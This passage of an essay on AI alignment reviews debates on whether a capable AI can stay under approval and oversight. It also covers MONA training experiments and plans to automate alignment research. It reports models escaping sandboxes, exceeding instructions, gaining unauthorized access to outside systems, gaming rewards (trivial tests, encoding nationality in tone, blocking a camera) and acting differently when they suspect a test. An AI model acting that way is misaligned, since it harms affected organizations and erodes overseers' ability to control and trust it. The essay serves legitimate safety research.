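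In the comments, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument is the same for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, and he guessed it also failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He wanted to know at what point it starts to work. One commenter suggested that danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it is tied to the real world. Ngo asked why the danger shouldn't begin with tasks half as hard, or ten times as hard. Another commenter admitted that nobody knew the exact threshold.

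Yudkowsky had given part of an answer in September 2021. He thought an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming dangerous, and said that if a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would immediately make that his plan. He considered science riskier because people have to judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment is a kind of planning. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 is therefore compatible with his argument, but it doesn't help locate the threshold for work in the real world.

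### Limits on how an AI plans

Ngo asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its time on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in an AI designing nanotechnology. If the design took the equivalent of 1,000 years of human thought, the AI would spend ten years on manipulation. He said the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished a thought about how to kill its operators.

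Ngo also suggested training an AI only on experiments that last a few hours or days. The AI might be excellent at analyzing them but lose track of what it was doing over a month, which would make a long plot difficult. Yudkowsky considered such limits sensible but insufficient. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) that could then handle passages of about 4,000.

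They also discussed obedience and other rules of conduct. Yudkowsky argued that a rulebook would need an unmanageable number of entries to do as well as an AI that works out what each situation requires. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who followed the discussion, pointed out that people often prefer to deal with rule-followers because they are easier to trust, even though they are less effective. This is a good defense of rules in general, but it doesn't help if the rules leave the AI too weak for the work.

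Of Ngo's suggestions, the closest to approval was an AI that mainly aims to produce plans with certain properties, such as deference to its user, and not just plans with certain results. In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky answered that such an AI is possible, but that requiring those properties tends to weaken its planning, and that the first AI with general human-level abilities probably won't be built that way.

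In the bridge example, if the overseer must always be able to cancel, the best remaining plan has a 90% chance of success instead of 100%. The other 10% are cases in which she wanted the project to stop. If she cancels for good reasons, she loses nothing she values. She loses more if she cancels by mistake, or if a competitor's AI finishes its bridge because nobody could stop it.

### Whether the planner or the plan is dangerous

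Shah wondered whether Yudkowsky's argument would apply to people too. If he or Yudkowsky were much smarter, he asked, would they be unable to write a plan that helped an alien civilization and left the aliens in control? Yudkowsky replied that he could write one, but wouldn't want to if the aliens had goals he objected to, such as eating their babies.

Shah concluded that the danger requires a planner with bad motives. Soares largely agreed. He said that most of the problem would be solved if developers had a powerful planner that accepted correction and only produced plans for achieving a given goal. He thought the hard part was getting the planner to aim at this.

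This concession is important because it means that planning ability alone doesn't defeat approval, and that the second half of the dilemma depends on a claim about training. Shah had complained that when he asked why an AI would have the wrong goal, people often told him instead how much damage it could do if it had one.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons in February 2022. The first was that training on a score produces goals that match the score only under training conditions, while the AI's abilities extend beyond those conditions. The second was that people make systematic errors when they rate things, such as treating a loss differently from an equal gain. An AI that learned exactly what produces their ratings would learn that it could raise its score by manipulating the people or taking control of the ratings. He concluded that even perfect training on such a score would be fatal.

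The argument about ratings applies mainly to an AI that wants a high future score, and much less to one guided by the overseer's present approval. But the second kind of AI would still inherit the overseer's errors, so if she cares too little about harm that takes decades to appear, the AI will too.

Yudkowsky's argument about goals applies to both kinds of agent. Shah imagined training an AI on people's judgments of its replies to emails and tweets, then using it for far more powerful work. He was unsure whether it would keep the right aims. Yudkowsky expected its planning ability to carry over but its willingness to accept correction to fail. Soares explained that nearly every problem rewards an AI for planning well, but most problems contain little information about what people value.

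Shah answered that internet text contains much of that information. Today's language models are evidence for this, since they can usually predict what people would object to. But Yudkowsky never doubted that a powerful AI would understand people, and a planner can use that understanding to avoid objections or get around them.

### Two branches for AI debate

Shah gave debate as an example of how people could oversee an AI smarter than they are. Copies of a model argue before a human judge, and training rewards the copy that persuades the judge. The first questions would be about topics like mathematical theorems. Later ones might be about whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and the last would be about what to do next to carry out a pivotal act.

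Yudkowsky asked what the judge should do if the answer to the last question was a DNA sequence to send to a laboratory and each AI said the other's plan was murderous. Shah expected that if training had worked perfectly, the debaters could break the justification for a good plan into steps people could understand.

But Yudkowsky doubted that the debaters would ever get that far. He thought a different kind of AI, which learned by acting in many environments, would end the world before a model trained on human text and people's ratings of its answers learned to design complicated new things. If a text model did learn to do science, he expected it to contain something that pursued goals.

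Steven Byrnes posed a similar dilemma about debate. If the debaters can't plan, they won't come up with the new ideas that people need from them. If they can plan well enough to do that, they can also plan to manipulate the judge or escape. He later said this was a false dichotomy.

Models that began by learning to predict text have since solved famous problems in mathematics, which weakens the branch of the dilemma in which debaters are useless. But these models also had a lot of training that rewarded correct results, so their success doesn't establish that debaters rewarded only by a judge would do as well.

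### Between the branches

An AI might plan very well for only one purpose, or only by some methods. *Context-dependent consequentialism* is an unfinished dialogue about whether an AI that could complete a six-month research project would also break into a server to get more chips.

One of them, Matt, thinks the ability to plan might not defeat approval. He sees how much an AI knows as separate from how widely it plans, so an AI could be very good at choosing experiments and know how to break into the server without ever using that knowledge to make plans. He expects an AI to learn many useful habits of thought that combine into good research, and these needn't include theft.

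The other participant replies that noticing what is missing and going to get it is one of a researcher's main habits, so an AI that had learned to do this in thousands of situations would probably do it with chips too. He claims that in any original six-month project, he could find more than ten parts that differ more from the AI's training than breaking into the server does. Matt has no refutation, although neither can say exactly how to measure the difference.

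If an AI is safe only because breaking in never occurs to it, getting better at finding new solutions makes it less safe, because it becomes more likely to think of breaking in. Byrnes's example of a man who takes pride in his honesty suggests a safer possibility, because the man can think of the trick and still reject it. Becoming cleverer would help him think of more tricks, but it wouldn't necessarily make him more willing to use them.

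So an agent between the two branches of the dilemma could plan freely and still reject plans its overseer would disapprove of. Its safety would depend on how much it cared about her disapproval, and on whether it kept caring as it became more capable. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible in principle but very hard to achieve on the first attempt, and no one, including Byrnes, has shown how to ensure it.

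### Agents that find a way out

Anthropic now tests its models in situations much like the one with the server. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe giving a model a routine task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the model can reach. The testers weaken the sandbox and leave something outside it that would help with the task.

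Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's new Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests, even though it was better at finding security flaws, a skill that should make escaping easier.

More capable models therefore don't always take more unapproved actions. Yudkowsky hasn't claimed that they must. He says only that safe behavior doesn't come by default, and he is mainly concerned with AIs far more powerful than these. The models also aren't purely approval-directed, so the tests are better evidence about planning in general than about approval.

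O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models still went outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehaved there far less often than earlier ones. This behavior looks more like that of Byrnes's honest man than that of an AI that never notices the opportunity. Simple measures, such as telling models the sandbox's rules, reduced how often they went outside by up to 96%. Some models may not have realized they were breaking a rule.

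Other tests had worse results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 internet access and turned off some of its usual safeguards. The model exceeded its instructions in nine of 43 test runs, with effects on real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Many of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to misbehave, so the scan doesn't show how often models misbehave when they can. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds milder cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on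 a real website when it shouldn't have.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk that misaligned behavior will cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after such incidents.

A more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves. If unapproved actions become 10 times rarer but each does 100 times as much harm, the expected harm increases tenfold. The 2026 tests measure how often models act without approval, while Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about what happens if a very powerful model does so even once.

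### Models that suspect a test

The improvement in Mythos 5.2 would be more reassuring if the model never suspected it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested might behave differently in real use.

Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and the model suspects a test in 950 of them. Only the other 50 show how it behaves when it isn't suspicious. Even if it does nothing wrong in those 50, its true rate of misbehavior when unsuspicious could still be as high as 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 50 scenarios might also be unusual in some other way.

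A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic has tried to tell the two apart by examining the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked awareness of testing to a specific choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

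Suspicion of being tested might make Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is in some tests and more dangerous in others. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that believes nothing around it is real has less reason to worry about breaking into a computer.

These results are stronger evidence that awareness of testing rises with capability than that unapproved action does. Awareness matters for the dilemma because G, the guarantee limit, depends on what overseers have good reason to believe. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A model could behave better and still be harder to vouch for if its overseers can no longer find out what it does when it thinks nobody is testing it.

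## 2022 to 2026: Training on approval and measuring what it costs

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about approval for years without measuring how much it would reduce an AI's performance. Developers can measure this by training one AI on results and another on an overseer's judgment of each step, then comparing how well they do the same task. Researchers at Google DeepMind made this comparison in 2025, after others had disputed whether the second AI would be useful.

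### Supervising steps instead of results

In 2022, Ought, the lab that had judges assess fragments of arguments about film reviews, made a general case for judging the steps in a system's reasoning. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* defines process-based systems as ones built from tasks that people can understand, with direct supervision of each reasoning step, whereas people supervise only the final result of outcome-based systems. For example, an outcome-based business adviser learns from which product launches and hires made money, while a process-based one learns from which decisions a supervisor with AI evaluation tools thought looked good beforehand.

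Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives two reasons to prefer judging an AI's steps rather than its results. Some tasks take too long for an AI to learn from their results. A 30-year forecast, for example, can't be scored until the 30 years have passed. An AI trained on results may also learn to get a good score by tampering with the measurement. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, and Ought wanted people to trust AI systems for similar reasons.

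But Ought conceded that developers can almost always improve a system's score on any one measure by training the whole system for it. Suppose a search engine has one part that rates authors' expertise and another that rates relevance. If its developers adjust both parts to please users, the expertise rating gradually stops measuring expertise. Developers had already turned to training whole systems in image recognition and language processing, where versions with understandable parts did much worse on standard tests.

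### Byrnes's objection

Holden Karnofsky, who had defended tool AIs in 2012, favored a version of this idea that he got mainly from Christiano. The AI thinks in a sealed environment, perhaps for hours, and then proposes a step such as sending an email. Occasionally, people pause to evaluate the proposal before anything happens. Training then changes only the thinking that led to the proposal. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, agreed that this solves a narrow problem. If an AI benefits from slight misbehavior that nobody notices, training doesn't reward it for that, so it doesn't learn to misbehave more.

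He thought a form of the dilemma remained. If the AI could think very little before each proposal, he wasn't worried about a plot, but he doubted that it could do much useful work. If it could think for hours, training would reward it for planning, inventing strategies and predicting its auditors, and it could use the same skills to escape. It might also come to care about what happened after the audit, because auditors usually approve of steps that turn out well. Karnofsky, in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, answered that he didn't expect the method to rule out dangerous planning, and only hoped that developers who avoided rewarding unintended behavior would have a chance of not getting it.

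Byrnes felt more strongly about the loss of capability, which he called potentially infinite, meaning that such an AI might accomplish nothing significant. He compared it to an employee who believes, each time she writes an email, that the world will end just before she sends it and that her boss will then judge how sensible it looked. She has no reason to care whether the project succeeds, so only the audits can keep it on course. If an AI designing an airplane proposes asking a bolt supplier how it tempers its steel, the auditor has to recognize that this would help more than any of a million similar proposals. The auditor might have to redo much of the project to know that.

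Training on approval also causes problems when an AI needs to gather information. Suppose an AI designing a laser sensor proposes paying $225 for a safety standard because it is unsure of one rule. The auditor can't tell whether the AI is unsure, only whether she would be. Training therefore favors seeking information that looks useful to her over information the AI needs.

Christiano's plan to have AI assistants examine randomly chosen actions would give the auditor much more time and knowledge. Byrnes agreed that thorough audits with AI help would reduce the disadvantage of limiting an AI to approved actions, though not eliminate it. He based his estimate on AIs that learn somewhat like human brains, and said it might not apply to language models. He also worried that there were good answers to his objections that he hadn't tried hard enough to find.

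### How MONA trains an agent

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepMind's method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which combines training that optimizes only one step ahead with an overseer who looks further. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, later told Byrnes that it was the same idea Byrnes had described, and that he was fairly sure he too had got it from Christiano.

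In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state sᵢ learns to choose the action aᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

Here r is the reward for a step, γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E is an average over what might happen next. An agent trained with MONA maximizes

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer can spend months on research before making the forecast, but must not base it on what actually happens after the action.

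Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. With invented scores, thorough tests earn 0.1 and the program then earns 0.7, because it fails some of them. Trivial tests also earn 0.1, but the program then earns 1. If γ is 1, ordinary training compares totals of 0.8 and 1.1, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA compares only the scores for the tests, which are both 0.1, so the agent has no reason to prefer either kind. If the overseer scores thorough tests even slightly higher, the agent learns to write them.

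Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained this way gains by influencing the current step and its rewards, but not later steps or their rewards. The current rewards include the overseer's approval, so the agent still has a reason to make each step look better than it is.

### Three tasks with a way to cheat

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was exploiting this gap in the scoring. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

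In the second, the model summarized an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from its summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any hint of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, which the monitor almost never flagged. The model described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it stressed how little money she had left.

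The third was a game on a four-by-four grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both boxes and score twice. The percentages for this game come from DeepMind's released data, as reported by Heath (2026) in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
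|---|---|---|
| Tests and programs | Higher score on the model's own tests, lower on hidden ones | Lower score on its own tests, higher on hidden ones |
| Loans | Nearly all answers right, using nationality | About 70% right, without using nationality |
| Boxes | Cheats 91.5% of the time, behaves as intended 7.7% | Cheats 0% of the time, behaves as intended 99.9% |

Both methods used the same rewards in the first two tasks, so the difference came from whether later rewards influenced earlier steps. In the box game, the researchers also used MONA to train an agent that already cheated every time, and it stopped cheating, so MONA's effect was not limited to keeping agents from discovering how to cheat.

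Ordinary training doesn't always find the exploit. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes using a first bid of 0.0001 or 0.01 to signal how much they could pay, but they eventually went back to competing, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspected a problem with the training setup.

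### What the agents gave up

MONA lost about 30 percentage points of accuracy on the loans. The designers didn't want those points, because the model could gain them only by using nationality. But if a model reading medical scans noticed a real sign of disease that no doctor recognized, and a doctor's forecast gave it no credit for recording the sign, MONA could lose the same 30 points and patients would be worse off. The experiments measure the performance lost by training on approval only where the overseer is right to reject the better-scoring strategy.

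Farquhar and colleagues accept that such losses will happen. They give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, making a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to find such a move, because the overseer has to see the move's value in advance.

The MONA paper also proves that an agent trained this way can outperform its overseer. Let V be the average score the overseer would get by carrying on herself. If the approval reward rᴬ for each action is the expected V after that action, a perfectly trained agent scores at least as well as she would, because at every step it chooses the action that would be best if she took over afterwards.

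MONA also limits what the agent can discover. Suppose a familiar plan earns 2 points. An unfamiliar one loses 1 point on the first step and gains 6 on the second, but the overseer would never think of the second step. She forecasts no gain, so the first step gets a score of −1 and the agent chooses the familiar plan. Ordinary training could find the unfamiliar plan, worth 5 points in total, but it could just as easily find a harmful plan with the same scores. MONA rejects both because the overseer doesn't foresee the later gain. The agent might persuade her by explaining the second step, if she can follow the explanation. Christiano's proposal to strengthen the overseer with AI assistants could also help her recognize more good plans.

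Developers can also let the agent look a few steps ahead and use the overseer's forecast only for what comes after. In the box game, looking further ahead tended to improve performance but made cheating more common. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. In real work, developers wouldn't know how many steps the shortest harmful trick takes.

### When approval stops protecting

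The method doesn't prevent exploits that fit into one step. In the programming task, for example, the model sometimes wrote programs that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Developers therefore need steps that are small enough to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage. But a very capable agent may be able to do great damage in one step, such as sending a single message.

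The source of the forecast matters too. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a second model, which was no longer being trained, make a decision from each summary, and they used that decision's score as the approval. Hidden references to nationality came back because they led the second model to the right answer. A prediction market could cause a similar problem. Traders who noticed the hidden clue would correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer might reward the summary without knowing why the traders were confident.

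Farquhar and colleagues say that even good forecasts don't guarantee safety. Each step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the overseer. An agent might also have goals that its training didn't reward, and use one approved step to commit its later selves to them. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this a reasonable concern in their blog post about the paper, though they don't think it must happen.

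### Learning to approve

In the box game, the researchers calculated the overseer's forecasts from a policy that already played perfectly. Nobody has such a policy for tasks that people want an AI to work out how to do. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the perfect forecasts with ones learned from examples. One program estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended play, and another the chance that it belonged to cheating. The agent's reward was the first estimate minus the second.

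In Heath's best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's experiment, and mostly failed at the game. An agent that can barely push a box has little chance to cheat. Because the agent had so little training, the gap between 11.9% and 99.9% doesn't measure how much learned approval reduces performance. Heath points out that longer training might produce a competent honest player or bring the cheating back.

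A MONA co-author said in an online discussion that producing forecasts good enough for a model to perform well was by far the biggest open question, and that he didn't think anyone had tried to solve it. Another participant doubted that companies needed research on toy problems, because he expected them to shorten the horizon anyway if training on long-term results caused trouble. The co-author replied that companies might not recognize the cause. For example, a programming agent could learn to leave out error checks to make its code run faster, and engineers might blame the later failures on bad luck. If a company first tried MONA only after such trouble began, the attempt would probably go badly, because nobody would have practiced giving the forecasts.

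Shah answered some of Byrnes's worries about context in the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues. If an agent booking a restaurant table clicks on the menu by mistake and a careless overseer approves, she can then approve going back, because she sees everything the agent has done so far. Shah would also let her see the immediate result of each click. He expected the agent to be inefficient but not useless, and took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes. His answer is convincing for a restaurant booking, where the overseer could do the job herself, but an airplane's designer may have reasons that don't appear in any record of the steps.

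### A supervisor in the agent's head

MONA's overseer can spend months on a forecast during training. The approval-directed agents in Byrnes's 2026 essay would instead consult an internal imitation of their overseer as they think. That imitation couldn't judge ideas the overseer couldn't understand, as in his nanotechnology example.

Byrnes's example of the man who admires an honest friend suggests a partial solution. Byrnes attributes the man's pride in his own honesty to a drive he calls Approval Reward, which he thinks is innate. In the comments, he added that the admired person might be Jesus or a cartoon character, and neither could judge an idea in string theory. A physicist who admires one of them can still take pride in doing research in a way that figure would approve of.

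So the imagined supervisor can judge how the physicist behaves without understanding her equations. That would help against an AI that knows it is deceiving someone, but it helps less with the town's flood plan, because an honest agent could recommend the disastrous pump schedule by mistake, and its pride wouldn't help it notice the error.

A commenter raised a different difficulty, that nothing corrects the imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good. He also suspected that some people behave well partly because their intelligence is limited, and that developers couldn't rely on such a limit in an AI because someone would copy the design and remove the limit. Byrnes replied that if a few people sometimes act from pride, then a brain can work that way, and he wanted to learn how, not copy pride directly into an AI.

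Byrnes also doubts, for a separate reason, that Christiano's method would produce very capable systems. He argues that imitating people can't teach an AI to keep learning as they do. Suppose an AI learns to imitate a chemist from everything she has written. A year later, she has founded a new field and thinks in terms she had never used. To keep imitating her, the AI would have to make the same discoveries, and learning to reproduce her earlier answers may not have taught it how. Byrnes therefore expects systems built by repeated imitation to matter about as much to the problem of superintelligent AI as internet search engines do.

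The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute this argument, because the models that produced them didn't learn only by imitation. The argument is weaker against MONA, which lets an agent find its own actions and asks the overseer only to evaluate them.

### What developers pay for now

Developers used to improve language models mainly by having them predict more text. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes a major shift to reinforcement learning, even though it gives a model between 1,000 and a million times less information to learn from per hour of training than text prediction does. A model that works for hours and then learns only whether its answer was right gets very little information from that work, and judging every step would give it more.

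Judging a model's individual steps can improve its performance as well as its safety. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model trained on judgments of each step was much more reliable at evaluating mathematical solutions than one trained on final answers. OpenAI didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

Judging an agent's actions can take a lot of computation. A commenter on MONA imagined an agent whose actions are about 10 tokens long, such as a single click, with three models debating each action for 10,000 tokens. The judges would then write 1,000 times as much as the agent. Shah thought a weak agent wouldn't need a debate, and suggested treating about 100 such actions as one step. The same debate would then be only 10 times as long as the step. Larger steps reduce the computation spent on judging, but they also weaken the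 protection, because the agent has more room to do something harmful within each step.

To avoid the expense of having an overseer judge every step, some researchers estimate each step's value from how often it leads to a correct answer and reward it accordingly. MONA excludes this kind of approval because it comes from outcomes and can reward a trick that works.

Others combine real judgments with outcome rewards. Anthropic once wrote that training only on judged steps might be the most promising path to safe systems "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities", and that it wanted to understand when mixing the two methods causes problems. Some safety researchers consider the mixture worse than either method alone, because an AI rewarded for both results and good-looking steps may learn to disguise how it gets the results.

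The loan experiment doesn't confirm this fear, although ordinary training there combined a monitor's judgment with a reward for the decision. It shows that judging a step didn't stop the model from cheating, but not that the judging taught the model to hide mentions of nationality. The researchers once reversed the monitor's score by accident, so that it rewarded these mentions, and the model still hid them. They think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

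Farquhar and colleagues advise companies not to use MONA yet, because today's systems can do only limited harm and people can still correct most of the systems' tricks. When asked why companies hadn't already adopted MONA if it worked, Shah didn't want to speculate in public about his own industry, but he said that no AI company was close to doing everything that would serve its own goals. He also said he expected MONA to lower the scores companies measure. Companies' reliance on outcome rewards is therefore only weak evidence that approval alone would fail.

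Training on approval alone probably sacrifices the most performance in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check millions of answers. It should sacrifice less in policy or long-range forecasting, where developers have few results to reward. A plan to protect the world from dangerous AI is more like policy because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody can practice it.

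## 2022 to 2026: Giving alignment research to AI systems

AI companies have their own version of bootstrapping. They want an AI weak enough to oversee to help work out how to make a slightly stronger AI safe, and then have that one help with the next. They don't expect the first AI to end the danger from AI itself, so T is the capability needed for good alignment research, which may be far below what Yudkowsky's pivotal acts require. The plan escapes the dilemma if overseers can still confirm that an AI that capable is safe and can tell its good research from its bad.

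### OpenAI's plan

Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that finding a method to align AI of any capability was probably very difficult. OpenAI planned instead to build and align a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. Leike, Schulman and Wu expected this system to be easier to align than a general-purpose AI or one much smarter than people, because it would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields. They thought language models were suitable because the models had already learned a lot about human values from the internet and didn't pursue goals of their own by default.

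People would gradually do less alignment research themselves and review more of the research done by AI systems. Leike and his colleagues believed that evaluating alignment research was substantially easier than producing it, especially with help from AI. They had some evidence that such help works, because people found 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms, even when the writers had deliberately made the summaries plausible but wrong.

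The plan lists the dilemma among its limitations. It concedes that any model good enough to contribute to alignment research may, unless it is already well aligned, be too dangerous to use. It gives no argument that this is false.

In July 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured and set a goal of solving the alignment problem within four years. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but couldn't see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

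In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Leike said he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of his team's tasks. If people have one hour of work left where they used to have 100, the same staff can produce up to 100 times as much research. But people still have to check the AI's work. If a project that once took 100 hours still needs five hours of checking, the team can produce at most 20 times as much. The plan therefore depends heavily on evaluation being easy. Leike told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he thought evaluating work was easier than generating it for many tasks, including alignment research.

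OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, after both leaders had left. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he continued to work on automating alignment research.

### An AI as good as the best human researchers

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith adopts Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that if people could align a superintelligence without help, they could also build an alignment MVP, because that is no harder, and then use it for the rest of the work. This approach is therefore feasible whenever the human-only approach is, and it may be feasible even if humans could not succeed alone.

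This argument shows only that the indirect route is at least as promising as the direct one, and both may fail. Carlsmith adds that AI systems able to take over the world could probably also do alignment research as well as the best people, since they would eventually have to align their own successors. He therefore expects someone to have an AI capable enough to do this research for at least a while before any takeover, but the difficulty is getting it to do the research safely.

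People could still check the results while the AI continued its research, and they would step in only when they found a problem. How well they could check depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds, illustrated here with the example of honesty.

| Kind of research | Example | How people evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | Raise a model's score on an honesty test | Read the score |
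| Normal science | Find out why a training method makes models more honest | Test predictions, repeat experiments, check the mathematics |
| Conceptual research | Decide whether honesty in tests means a far more capable model wouldn't seize power | Think and argue about it |

People have a good record of evaluating normal science but a much weaker one with conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy and forecasting, so Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first. AI systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on better ways to evaluate conceptual research, including ways to help human judges and to test how a model behaves on tasks nobody can check. He isn't sure how much this would help, and he doubts, for example, that AI assistance would let average online gig workers evaluate new research in string theory.

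### Redwood's conditions for deferring to AI

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research considers what happens when people can no longer keep up. It defines deferring as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside dangers and making strategic decisions. People would keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

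The hope is that the first such systems would make later ones safer. Redwood describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which an AI is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so. This extends Christiano's idea that a somewhat corrigible assistant would help correct its own faults, and it is equally vulnerable to errors that accumulate unnoticed over many rounds. To be in the basin, the first systems would have to meet several conditions:

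- They aren't scheming, which means secretly working against their overseers in pursuit of other goals.
- They try to do what people want even on long, confusing tasks where nobody can check the result.
- Their judgment is about as good as that of top human experts, including on philosophical and strategic questions.
- They stay that way, and continue to accept correction, while doing the equivalent of decades of human work.
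- They have enough time before a rival's AI or some other outside danger causes a catastrophe.

The essay mostly assumes a separate solution to scheming, although it calls scheming a large part of the difficulty. It therefore assumes much of what approval was supposed to guarantee. The remaining problem is still hard, because an AI with no hidden aims can still give bad advice about when to build its successor.

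Redwood calls the extra effort of staying in the basin a tax. If developers could reach some level of capability in six months but would need nine to do it safely, they would need a three-month lead over any rival who ignored safety. The AI systems could gain some of that time, for example by helping countries reach an agreement. If people made a good start, Redwood thinks the systems would perhaps have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. That figure is a guess, and most of the uncertainty is about whether people would make a good start.

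Redwood recommends deferring to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than required, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. In the terms of the dilemma, developers should choose an AI just above T because it has the best chance of being below G.

A more capable AI would work faster but may not save much time. Suppose people need 90 days to prepare, and the AI then has a year's worth of human research to do. An AI that works 20 times as fast as a person finishes the research in 18 days, while one that works 500 times as fast finishes in less than a day. The total falls only from about 108 days to 91.

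The minimum might still be dangerously high. Alignment has few examples to learn from, so an AI might have to learn from scarce evidence as efficiently as the best human experts. If it learned that well from all the data a computer can take in, it could quickly become far superhuman at many other things. Redwood doesn't know whether deferring requires this ability. It is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says that deferring in a hurry would be hugely risky and more time would be much better.

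### Whether the problem needs a genius

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject this plan. They argue that an AI with merely human abilities couldn't solve alignment and, if it were honest, would say so. In their view, the work would take an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, which nobody could trust until alignment was solved. Their argument applies the safe-but-insufficient dilemma to alignment research instead of a pivotal act.

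*If anyone builds it everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes this passage and denies that the AI has to surpass the geniuses. Developers would start by building agents comparable to the most competent and trustworthy people alive. The agents would then work on aligning AI much smarter than themselves. A thousand of these agents, each working 30 times as fast as a person, would do 30,000 years of research in one year.

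That helps only if large amounts of good work can solve the problem. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* compares alignment to digging at a site where there may be bedrock under the sand. Enough shovels can move any amount of sand, but they can't break the rock. AI systems might make steady progress at interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, without ever learning how to guarantee that an AI accepts correction. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI can help with interpretability, but they point out that people could see an AI plotting to take over and still not know how to build one that won't.

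The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against part of this objection. An AI that people could still use without disaster helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of brilliant people had failed to prove. So an AI can apparently solve some problems this hard before it becomes too dangerous to use. However, unlike that proof, a solution to alignment can't be checked by any existing program.

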